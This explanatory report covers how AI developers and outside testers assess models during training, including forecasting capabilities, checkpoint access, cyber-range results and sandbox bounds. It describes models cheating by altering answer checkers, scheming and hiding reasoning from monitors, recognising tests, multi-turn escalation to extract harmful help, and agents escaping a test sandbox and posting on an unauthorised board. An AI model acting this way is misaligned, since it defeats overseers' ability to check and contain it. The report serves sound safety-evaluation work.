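since 10^1.91 is roughly 81. A fourfold increase multiplies the odds by 14, from 0.11 to 1.57, which corresponds to a success rate of 61%. A developer who tests after every fourfold increase, as Anthropic once planned to, could see a model fail nine times out of ten and find at the next test that it succeeds more often than not. A model that started at 21% would reach 79%.

Besides leaving less room for such surprises, shorter intervals allow each test to be smaller. Suppose the developer wants to start a full assessment before the success rate passes 20%. The trigger is then the rate that would grow to 20% by the next test, and each test needs enough attempts to give a model at the trigger a 95% chance of at least one success. With the S-curve above, this gives:

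| Growth between tests | Next success rate, starting from 10% | Trigger | Attempts per test | Attempts per hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 14% | 15% | 19 | 480 |
| 1.5 times | 19% | 10.3% | 28 | 320 |
| 2 times | 29% | 6.2% | 47 | 310 |
| 4 times | 61% | 1.7% | 171 | 570 |
| 6 times | 77% | 0.8% | 368 | 950 |

Testing after every doubling takes fewer attempts in total than testing after every fourfold increase, because a success rate of 6.2% is much easier to detect than one of 1.7%. The total rises again when the intervals are very short.

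But running the attempts is only part of the work. Somebody also has to do the brief extra training, connect the tools and interpret the results for each checkpoint. If this takes as much work as 100 attempts, the total is equivalent to about 980 attempts for testing at every doubling and 900 for testing at every fourfold increase, so the longer interval takes slightly less work. Reading the results can also be a bottleneck. The developers of 801-30B ran dozens of evaluations on every checkpoint and used AI agents to keep track of the findings, which were too many for any team to read.

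The calculation depends heavily on how steep the curve is, which the developer doesn't know until the rise has happened. If the success rate went from 10% to 90% within a single doubling, a model at 10% would reach 59% after only a 1.5-fold increase.

Spacing tests by growth in computation also leaves a long gap late in a single run. If a run uses the same amount of computation every day for 100 days, the last fourfold increase lasts from day 25 to day 100. Testing every ten days would limit growth in the last interval to a factor of 1.11. A fixed growth factor therefore suits a series of separate models better than the end of a long run, when the checkpoints are usually at their most capable. The shrinking intervals that Hillebrandt proposed would avoid this long gap.

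### Forecasting later ability from early signs

A developer who could predict where the S-curve begins would need fewer tests before then. Researchers have argued for years about whether this is possible. In 2022 Wei and colleagues described abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly, with models performing no better than chance up to a certain scale and then improving quickly. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the scoring made the improvement look sudden. For instance, if the chance of getting each digit right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the chance of getting a whole five-digit number right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%.

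Better scoring doesn't remove every jump. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) scored two benchmarks by the probability the model gave to the correct answer, and the scores still stayed flat before rising suddenly. They also point out that the result people care about is often all or nothing. An attack on a computer either works or fails, even if the underlying skill improved gradually. So partial credit may give earlier warning of a jump in practical ability, but it doesn't make the jump less dangerous.

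Snell and colleagues then tried to predict the start of the rise from models that had not yet reached it. They fine-tuned checkpoints of a model with 3 billion parameters on different numbers of examples of a task. The fine-tuned checkpoints began to beat chance at an earlier stage of pre-training than the ordinary ones, and more examples moved the starting point earlier still. The method describes performance by

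performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B,

where L is the prediction error, B is performance at chance level, A is the rate of improvement, and E is the error at which improvement starts. This starting point depends on the number of examples D:

E = k × (log D)^α + C.

The researchers fitted k, α and C to the fine-tuned checkpoints, then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt. This gave a prediction for the model without fine-tuning, which they checked on models with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

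On all four tasks, the prediction came within 0.1 nats of the true starting point. To find out how much warning this would give, Snell and colleagues left out the later checkpoints. On MMLU, the academic knowledge benchmark, they could predict the rise from models trained with 4.3 times less computation. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the factor was 3.9, and on the other two tasks it was 1.9 and 2.3. These are the best cases, and on GSM8K one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

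With fourfold growth between tests, a lead of 4.3 times is just enough to warn of the rise one test ahead, but a lead of 1.9 times is too short. OpenAI has predicted some results across a thousandfold increase in computation, but only on tasks where the small models already had some success.

A forecasting error of 0.1 nats may also matter more for large models. Snell and colleagues applied their method to LLaMA 2, whose largest version has 70 billion parameters and solved only 0.16% of the problems in APPS, a hard programming benchmark. They predicted that the rise would start when the model's own error was 0.15 nats lower, which would take about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check the prediction because no such model existed. By their estimate, a difference of 0.15 nats at this scale corresponds to a model more than four times as large, so a forecast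 that is off by 0.1 nats could misjudge the required size by a wide margin.

The method also requires the developer to train a checkpoint on the task it is worried about, which may create a more dangerous model than the one it set out to test. Snell and colleagues expect fine-tuning to reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

Forecasts can fail even when the small models are well past the start of the rise. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores improved smoothly enough to extrapolate on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, larger models did worse, or their scores went up and down, jumped suddenly, varied too much, or showed no trend. Trends can also differ between studies of the same task. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another that gave models more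 answers to choose from.

The 39% figure comes from ordinary benchmarks, so it isn't an estimate for dangerous capabilities. It does suggest that a developer should demonstrate a reliable trend for each capability before replacing a test with a forecast. More elaborate methods have not solved the forecasting problem. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), whose predictor uses more than computation and average error, still calls reliable prediction of task performance a challenge.

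The training of 801-30B shows how a change in data or method can make a forecast wrong. Its developers trained two pilot versions before the main run and revised the data and the method after each. After one trillion tokens each, the average score on 22 benchmarks was 47.8 for the first pilot, 52.0 for the second and 56.8 for the main run. A forecast based on the first pilot would have been 9 points too low, even with a perfect estimate of the effect of computation. The developers used the pilots to find faults and did not try to extrapolate scores from them.

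For AI agents, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six methods. They fitted each method to older models and checked its predictions for newer ones, using 38 models in all. The typical error ranged from 8 to 20 percentage points. The best method first used a model's release date to predict its general ability, then used that to predict its benchmark score. A similar method, with an error of about 10 points, gave these forecasts for January 2026:

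| Benchmark | With simple tools and prompts | With the best known tools and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking tasks) | 55% | 66% |

Elicitation made more difference than the choice of forecasting method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the software problems with the researchers' simple tools and 62% with the best public ones. The backtests covered questions and short exercises rather than long agent tasks, and the forecasts did not account for models that spend more computation on each answer.

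Forecasts based on models' release dates predict what the best models across the field will be able to do by a given date. A developer can use these forecasts to decide when to have a full assessment ready. But they can't show whether the developer's latest checkpoint has jumped ahead of the trend, so they are a poor reason to skip a test.

### What the path of training reveals

A test of the finished model shows how it behaves now. The record of its training can also show when a behaviour appeared, which rewards came before it and what the developers did about it.

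Suppose a monitor finds that a model has started to cheat on programming exercises. The developers compare the last checkpoint that rarely cheated with the first that often did, then look at the exercises the model practised in between. They find several where it earned full marks by changing the program that checked its answers. They can repair those exercises and restart training from the earlier checkpoint. Testing only the finished model would have revealed the cheating but probably not its cause.

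A 2026 proposal asks outside organisations to carry out assessments of this kind, called training-run assessments, as a standard part of AI safety work. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developers don't share. A model might learn to do this during long reinforcement learning, if pretending to share the developers' aims earned it higher rewards. At first it would probably have to work out this strategy in its written reasoning, and it would sometimes misbehave where it was being watched. Further training could remove both kinds of evidence:

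- Each time the developers caught and punished the model, it would learn more about where they look.
- If training rewarded short reasoning, the model might stop writing down a strategy it had already mastered.
- Developers who found alarming passages in the reasoning might train the model on more innocent examples, which could change its wording and leave its aims alone.

The finished model might then pass every test. The argument therefore depends on whether scheming would be easier to detect halfway through training than at the end. The proposal estimates the chance of this at somewhat more than 50%, but that is a judgement, since nobody has yet observed a competent schemer emerge from ordinary training. Some weaker evidence supports it, as OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported that models reason about how a grader will score them. But if researchers learned to recognise scheming from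 a model's internal workings, they could examine the finished model and would have much less need for its training history.

The case for testing capabilities during training is narrower. If the tests of the finished model are reliable, it doesn't matter how the model acquired its abilities. But a developer could train a model to hide a skill until someone enters a secret phrase. Testers would be unlikely to guess the phrase, but it would appear in the training data. A fully trained model might also be too dangerous to test, in which case an earlier, weaker checkpoint may be the last one testers can examine safely.

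The proposal distinguishes three levels of access. In checkpoint tests, outsiders either send tests for the developer to run or examine the checkpoints themselves. Examining them directly is better because outsiders can follow up on surprises. In data inspections, they read the training examples, the tasks and the model's attempts at them. In process reviews, they study the developer's record of what it noticed during training and how it responded.

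Deeper access puts more of the company's secrets at risk. Training data is valuable mainly in bulk, so a company can let outsiders work on its own computers and limit how much they take away. But an important detail of a training method may fit in one sentence, and the company can't stop an assessor from remembering it. The proposal suggests starting with old training runs, or with the data used between two checkpoints that behave very differently. It also notes that this work can be done during training, whereas testing the finished model delays its release.

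### Who gets to see the checkpoints

Outside testers have had access to early versions of some models for years, but usually only shortly before release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had given outside testers early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI also gave them early checkpoints of GPT-5.

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects dates from the companies' reports that show how little time testers can have. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on September 22, 2025, a week before launch. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 4, 2025, and had preliminary findings ten days later.

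A snapshot from the last week gives some warning about the product but almost no evidence of when a behaviour began. If the developer trains the model further, the published result may not apply to the version people use. Later evaluations didn't always include earlier checkpoints. For example, METR (2026) lists access to the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the model's raw reasoning for its assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication.

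On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations for longer assessments inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes its promise of access to checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. The blogger thezvi sets out the individual terms:

- METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks and monitoring records, and it sets its own priorities within the agreed limits.
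- Apollo Research will send six people for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, using selected checkpoints, training data and records of how OpenAI intervened.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study models' internal workings during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.

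METR's and Apollo's work comes close to a training-run assessment, and Apollo's also includes a form of process review. But their access is much narrower than the "employee-like" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or commercial reasons. OpenAI says that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

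Who picks the checkpoints matters because Apollo could miss a behaviour that appeared and disappeared between two of the checkpoints OpenAI selected. METR's right to sample its own checkpoints gives better protection, but it covers only one run. The publication rules seem more favourable to Apollo. OpenAI may remove confidential details from Apollo's reports, but it may not remove a finding simply because it is unflattering, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

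These first assessments cover how models behave and whether safeguards work. None tests whether a checkpoint has crossed a capability threshold, so outsiders will still have to rely on OpenAI's word about whether its early capability tests triggered a warning at the right time.

### When repeated tests stop measuring

Frequent testing has a drawback that the table of intervals doesn't show. If developers change a model whenever it fails a test, they gradually select for models that pass it. This can happen even if nobody trains the model on the test.

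Suppose a test initially catches a bad behaviour every time, and each attempt to fix the behaviour has a 60% chance of removing it, a 30% chance of changing nothing and a 10% chance of hiding it from the test. If the developers keep trying until the model passes, they will end up with a hidden problem in 10 out of every 70 cases, or one in seven, even though the test missed nothing at the start. Redwood Research similarly argues that real tests are reliable only if training hasn't made bad behaviour harder to detect without removing it.

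When a model does better on a test after training, it can be hard to tell whether its behaviour has improved or it has only become better at recognising the test. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained two models, o3 and o4-mini, to reason about rules against deception before they acted. The rate at which the models withheld or distorted relevant information then fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. Such a large drop probably includes some real improvement, but OpenAI warns that the models may also have become better at recognising tests. It is impossible to tell from the rates alone how much of the drop came from that.

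OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release, along with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. These requirements are sensible, but they make more depend on the results, which gives the people who run the training a strong reason to get rid of bad ones quickly.

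One answer is to withhold some tests from the developers. Suppose ten versions of a model all misbehave in 10% of cases, and the developers pick the one that does best on a test of 100 cases. By luck, that version will probably misbehave in only about 5% of them, but on a fresh set of cases the rate would be around 10%. Outside assessors can hold a fresh set and report only whether the model passed. The developers still learn something from each result, so the set becomes less reliable with repeated use. It also won't catch a model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test.

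OpenAI has proposed several rules for reinforcement learning, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide bad intentions there. Developers should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further progress. The rule on graders doesn't stop developers from reading the reasoning themselves and adding training examples to change what they dislike, which applies some of the same pressure more slowly.

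Developers can also replace tests as they find new failures. In 2026 OpenAI's staff tried out a model trained for very long tasks and saw it fail in ways that the existing tests had missed. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model's training and monitoring, and then restored limited access. The new tests cover more than the old ones, but they are probably better evidence about the next model than about this one, which had already been trained to correct those same failures.

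The objection is weaker for capabilities, because developers normally want capable models and so have little reason to train an ability away. But if scoring above a threshold triggers costly safeguards, a developer may have a reason to stop just below it or to remove the knowledge the test covers. Brief extra training is a useful check, since a model that has only learned to avoid the test questions may recover the skill after a few examples.

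A test's value also depends on how the developers respond to a bad result. The test keeps most of its value if they remove a cause by repairing the flawed exercise that rewarded cheating and going back to a checkpoint from before the cheating began. If they instead train the existing model further on examples of good behaviour, they may change only the behaviour the test measures. The finished model can look the same in both cases, but a process review would show which response the developers chose. Reviewers don't yet have a standard for how many corrections of the second kind are too many.

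## Testing single steps of a long task

Breaking into a company's network can take an expert days and dozens of actions. When a model fails at the whole task, testers can't tell from the result whether it went wrong at the first action or the last. So they divide the task into milestones they can check, such as gaining control of a particular computer, and give partial credit for each one the model reaches. The total score can rise over several generations of models before any of them completes the task.

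### Scoring the parts

The simplest method is to start the model at the beginning and record how far it gets. But if it gets stuck at step 5, testers learn nothing about its ability at later steps. They can instead start it at each milestone in turn, with the earlier work already done. Google DeepMind did this in 2024. It estimated how often a model got from one milestone to the next, then multiplied these rates to estimate how often it would complete the whole task.

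Suppose a task has four steps, and a model succeeds at them 50%, 40%, 30% and 20% of the time. It would complete the whole task in only 1.2% of runs, so testers would need about 250 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing one success. If they instead tested each step 20 times, for a total of 80 short runs, they would probably see several successes at every step.

The product may be too high because a model that starts each stretch from a perfect state never has to deal with its own earlier mistakes. It may be too low if the model could have found a route that skips some milestones, since testers measure only the route they thought of.

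Newer tests deal with the first problem by keeping the model's earlier work. Schmid's *Evaluating Agents Beyond the First Prompt* describes EvoCode-Bench, which divides 26 programming tasks into 227 rounds, with 5 to 15 rounds per task. In each round the model gets a new request and continues in the same workspace, so a poor decision in round 2 can still cause trouble in round 9. Testers can see which round the trouble starts in, but they can no longer measure a late round separately from the earlier ones.

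### What 32 steps do to a success rate

Suppose a task has 32 steps, a model has to complete them in order, and its chance of success at each step is p, whatever happened before. Its chance of completing the task is then p^32. The average number of steps it completes before its first failure is

p(1 − p^32) / (1 − p).

| Success per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 | Chance of no complete run in ten |
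|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 99% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | almost zero |

A developer who made only ten full runs of each model would probably score both the 80% model and the 90% model at zero. Partial credit would reveal the improvement, because the 90% model would complete more than twice as many steps on average. Above 90%, small gains per step lead to large gains overall. Going from 95% to 99% on each step raises the completion rate from about one run in five to nearly three in four.

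This sensitivity makes forecasts from single steps imprecise. If testers test the model ten times on each of the 32 steps and it succeeds in 95% of the 320 attempts, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 percentage points. Within that margin, the chance of completing the whole task varies from 9% to 43%. The testers could be confident that the model could sometimes complete the task, but they wouldn't know whether it would do so rarely or often.

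### Recovery and blocked steps

Real models can often recover from a failed step. If the 90% model detects every failure and gets one retry with the same chance of success, its success rate per step rises to 99% and its chance of completing the task rises from 3% to 72%. If it detects only half its failures, its chance of completing the task is 16%. A single-step test that allows only one attempt per step would miss this ability, which may matter more than skill at any particular step. But some failures can't be undone, such as when the model locks itself out of the system.

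One very hard step has the opposite effect. Suppose a model succeeds 99% of the time on each of 31 steps and always fails the remaining one. Its average success rate per step is 96%, which would imply a 26% chance of completing the task if all steps were equally hard, but its real chance is zero. If the steps are independent, differences in difficulty can only lower the chance of completion for a given average rate. Bottleneck assessments rely on the extreme case, in which a single step is impossible.

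Success can also depend on conditions that affect every step. Suppose a model succeeds at 99% of steps on half of all networks and at 81% on the other half. Its average rate is 90%, but it would complete about 36% of its runs, because it usually finishes runs on the easy networks and nearly always fails on the difficult ones. Testers who knew only the average would expect it to complete 3%.

### A simulated attack on a company

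The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested many models on *The Last Ones*, a simulated 32-step attack on a small company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take over the network completely. A chart in The Decoder groups the steps into nine milestones, ending with the full takeover. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alarms carries no penalty.

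AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives the results from April 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished the attack. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens, and AISI expects a larger budget would have brought further progress.

GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish. AISI first reported that it completed 2 of 10 runs, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. AISI later reported 3 of 10. A chart in The Decoder shows GPT-5.5 averaging around 22 steps, about the same as Mythos Preview.

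AISI then received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed the attack in 6 of 10 runs. With so few runs, the increase from 3 could easily be luck. But the newer checkpoint also completed *Cooling Tower* in 3 of 10 runs. No model had finished this simulated attack on an industrial control system before, so a developer who had tested only the earlier checkpoint would have missed this capability.

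Testers who always start a model at the beginning of a task may not learn how well it handles the later steps. On *Cooling Tower*, for example, the earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office computer systems that come before the industrial ones, so AISI couldn't tell whether it was any good at attacking industrial equipment. The testers could have found out by also starting the model beyond those systems.

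### Whether step counts foretold complete runs

The arithmetic above suggests that models were much closer to completing the attack than Opus 4.6's average of 16 of 32 steps might imply. In a chain of equally hard, independent steps, that average corresponds to a success rate of a little over 95% per step and a 22% chance of completing the attack. A model with that chance would still fail all ten runs about 9% of the time. Given the average, complete runs by a slightly better model should not have been surprising.

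The same calculation gives Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 a 46% chance of completing a run, but each completed only about 30% of its runs. That difference could be luck, or the later steps could be harder than the early ones. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, little better than Opus 4.6. The model seems to have either got stuck somewhere past the middle or finished. If so, the best early sign of a complete run would have been progress on the section where models usually stop, and averaging over all 32 steps would have partly hidden that progress.

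Tests of separate skills gave a weaker warning, and only when they were hard enough. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It's Hyped Up to Be?* reports that Mythos Preview scored above 85% on fairly easy hacking exercises, but several models that could not complete the attack also scored above or near 85%. Hard exercises separated the models better. On expert-level tasks, Digital Watch gives pass rates of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, against 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview were also the only models that had completed *The Last Ones* by then. Still, nobody could have calculated the number of complete runs from these pass rates. Mythos Preview later succeeded every time on six isolated tasks that would each take an expert at least eight hours, but its newer checkpoint still failed 4 of 10 runs of *The Last Ones* and 7 of 10 runs of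 *Cooling Tower*.

In June 2026, another research group found much the same gap on a different set of simulated networks (*AgentCyberRange*, 2026). Models completed a fair share of the individual attack tasks but were still far from reliable over a whole attack. They struggled with long chains of actions after the initial break-in, and their results often varied widely from one run to the next. On this evidence, a reasonable forecaster would have expected complete attacks to become more common, but would have had little idea how soon they would be reliable.

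It took only a few months, at least on small networks without human defenders. On December 1, 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results on a harder simulated network with stronger security. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it finished. An infrastructure fault unrelated to the test cut short one other run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

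Twelve successes in twelve runs show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate is at least 78%. Such a large gain over the older model doesn't require an equally large gain in skill. In a 32-step task, raising the success rate per step from 93% to 99.2% would raise the share of completed runs from about 10% to about 78%. These figures are only an illustration, because *Zero Energy* may not have a fixed number of steps.

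Partial credit is also harder to give on *Zero Energy*. AISI deliberately planted no route through the network, so the testers couldn't list the right steps in advance. They could still give credit for intermediate results, such as control of one of the network's three main parts, but a model might make a lot of progress before reaching any of them. As models begin to find their own routes, a step count will become a less useful early warning.

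AISI seems to have expected *Zero Energy* to last longer. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the test took five months to design, build and secure, and "was solved the first time we used it". AISI could tell from the earlier results that models were improving fast, but evidently not how difficult to make the next test.

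The result has important limits. A configuration error let both Astra models start further inside the network than AISI intended. The network had automated protection on its computers but no security team to respond, and its software lacked the most recent updates, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). AISI had also switched off the models' own safeguards. In the next version, it plans to start models both outside and inside the network. This would be a simple milestone test to distinguish a model that can't get in from one that gets in but can't go further.

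Once a simulation exists, running it can cost little. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, and the median run took about 15 hours. A developer with a suitable simulation therefore has little reason to rely on single steps to save money. But a full run gives the model much more freedom to act than a short exercise. And when models complete none of their runs, single steps are still the best way to see whether they are improving.

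### Good answers without finished laboratory work

In the simulated attacks, models did well on separate tasks before they completed full runs. In biology, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a trial in which 153 novices worked in a physical laboratory, some with access to language models and some with only ordinary internet resources. Both groups began with very little experience, averaging 4.3 and 4.6 points on a 30-point scale. Those with language models were no more likely to finish the laboratory work.

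Of the participants with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. Each group had about 76 people, so the difference is four people versus five. With numbers this small, a rough calculation suggests that the true completion rate with AI could be anywhere from about a fifth of the rate without it to nearly three times that rate.

The gain on individual tasks was also uncertain. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the 95% range ran from 0.74, a substantial loss, to 2.62. If the true gain was 1.4 and participants had to succeed at three such tasks in a row, AI would lead to about 2.7 times as many completions. The trial didn't show such an increase, but with so few completions it could hardly rule one out.

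Written tests had suggested a much clearer benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered biology questions and did coding exercises, again with or without AI. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it, and the odds of a correct answer were about four times as high with AI. The one exception was a long-answer virology test, on which novices scored 0.534 with AI and 0.582 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites another study in which people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol if they used AI. CSIS points out that this result doesn't show whether they could carry out the protocol.

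A simple calculation shows how both kinds of result could be true. Suppose a project requires a good plan followed by three manual steps, and novices succeed at each of the four 40% of the time. They would complete the project 2.6% of the time. If AI raised the success rate for planning to 90% but did nothing for the manual steps, a written test would show a large improvement, but the completion rate would rise only to 5.8%. A trial with 153 people would probably be too small to detect that difference.

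The model did all the work itself in the hacking simulations, so the isolated exercises tested many of the skills it needed for the whole attack. In the laboratory a person had to do the work, and the written tests left out skills like steady pipetting and noticing that a cell culture has gone wrong. Testers who divide a task into steps therefore have to include the steps the model can't do. Otherwise scores on the steps they measure can improve for years without more people completing the task.

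The trial used models from mid-2025, so it didn't measure how much current ones would help. A newer model might be better at guiding someone through manual work, for instance by recognising a mistake in a photograph. The benefit would also depend on the user, since an expert who already has the manual skills might mainly need help with planning.

### From one prompt to a conversation

Many tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests consist of a single message and reply, so they too can leave out the later steps. In recommendations published on November 13, 2026, Anthropic warned that people get harmful information out of models by escalating gradually. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* quotes the company's conclusion that "a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth".

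Business Standard describes one of Anthropic's examples, in which a user asks for help finding a financially secure partner for a recently widowed relative, then gradually turns the conversation into preparation for a romance scam. Each question might seem harmless alone, but together they suggest that the user wants to target vulnerable people. A test that scored each message separately could pass a model that had helped with the whole plan.

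Anthropic recommends having a second AI model play the user, so that each message can respond to the tested model's last reply. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate reply at any point. This resembles the 32-step chain, except that success here means giving no bad reply at any step. If 99% of replies were acceptable and each was independent, a model would pass 95% of five-reply conversations and 72% of 32-reply ones. In practice, a simulated user who keeps looking for a weakness could make later replies more likely to be inappropriate than earlier ones.

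Two models can seem almost equally safe on single prompts but differ widely in longer conversations. Anthropic found that the earlier models Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 97.2% and 98.6% of single requests that involved a clear risk to the user's wellbeing. In longer conversations, the rates were 56% and 86%, so the gap grew from 1.4 percentage points to 30. The conversations may have covered more difficult situations than the single requests, so length may not explain all of the difference.

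To measure the effect of length, testers need to keep the situations the same. *CompanionSafe* (2026), a test for AI companions, runs each of its 1,300 scenarios as a conversation of one, three, five and seven turns. One model plays a user trying to bring out a particular kind of harmful behaviour, and the tested model isn't told which kind. Every conversation starts afresh, so the simulated user can approach the harmful request more slowly in a seven-turn version than in a five-turn one. The comparison therefore measures what an attacker gains from having more turns to plan with, as well as how well the model holds up.

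A model can also perform worse in a longer conversation. *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, by finisky, summarises experiments by Microsoft Research and Salesforce Research on 15 models, including GPT-4.1 and o3. When the researchers spread one instruction over several messages instead of giving it all at once, performance fell by 39% on average. Most of the drop came from inconsistency. Aptitude, roughly how well the models did in their better runs, fell by only about 15%, while a measure of unreliability more than doubled.

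A single-prompt test can therefore make a model look both safer and more capable than it is in a conversation. For an ordinary user who tries once, the 39% drop is probably the better guide to how useful the model is. Someone with a harmful aim who can start over many times and recognise a good answer may lose little more than the 15%.

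## Keeping early tests bounded and reversible

A test of a whole long task has to give the model tools, time and often some kind of network, so the model can do more damage than in a short exercise if something goes wrong. To limit the damage, testers can bound the test by capping what the model can output, use, reach or spend. They can also try to make the test reversible, so they can restore everything the model changed. In 2026, developers found that models had reached other people's systems during tests and training runs the developers had thought were contained.

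### What each bound limits

Each bound reduces the harm a model can do, but also what the test can measure:

| Bound | Harm it limits | What the test can no longer show |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, such as only the letters A to D | The model can't write code or persuasive text | Whether it can plan or carry out anything |
| Tools, such as a command line | It can't run programs or change files | Whether it can act on what it knows |
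| Network | It can't reach other people's computers | Skill at online research and at attacks on live systems |
| Running time and computing budget | It has less time to look for ways around the other bounds | Abilities that take days of persistence |
| Number of copies | Fewer attempts, and no division of labour | Rare successes, and what a group can do |
| Human contact | It can't deceive or pressure anyone | Persuasion, and how much it helps real users |

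A multiple-choice test is tightly limited in every respect, so it carries very little risk, but it can't measure persistence. A model that scores well on network security questions may stop after an hour of real hacking, while one with a mediocre score may continue for days until it finds a route the testers didn't anticipate.

Testers can't always limit a test as tightly as they would like. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes this problem in Codex, the company's coding agent, which runs in a sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can access. By default, the sandbox blocks the network, so the agent can't upload private data, but it also can't download software it needs. The agent can read most files on the user's computer, some of which may contain passwords, because many programming tools wouldn't work otherwise. Testers face similar choices. If a model can't install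 software, a hacking test partly measures how well the model copes without it. If a server supplies the software, the model might escape through that server, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Figures in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggest that longer running times carry their own risk. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit flaws in software. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. These made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an unauthorised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The agents that drove the incident had also used an extremely large amount of reasoning.

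Limiting the models' effort, or letting them give up, would probably have removed much of the risk. But a first success on an unsolved task is some of the most valuable evidence a test can produce. A developer could run those tasks last, separately and under closer watch.

An escape that is very unlikely in one run becomes likely over enough runs. If each run has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1% for 100 runs and 63% for 10,000. Testers need many runs to detect rare abilities, but they can do them in small batches and read the results of each batch before starting the next. If copies of the model can exchange notes, the runs are no longer independent, because a copy that finds a way out can share it with the others.

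Persuasion is hard to test without people, but testers can use volunteers who have agreed to take part, unlike the TaskRabbit worker in 2023.

Evaluators also tend to remove the safeguards that restrain a model in ordinary use, because these would hide part of its ability. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), models taking ExploitGym can be more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding computer systems if they run with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. The company made this measurement itself, after the incident, but it suggests that trying to draw out a model's full ability can make a test much more dangerous. Monitoring is a precaution that uses computing power but doesn't lower the score unless the model notices it and behaves differently.

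### Stopping a test and undoing it

Stopping a test prevents the model from doing anything more, but doesn't undo what it has already done. If all its actions took place on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer running on a real one, testers can delete the machine and start again from a clean copy. Deleting the machine can't recall a message, make disclosed data private again or reverse a change to someone else's system.

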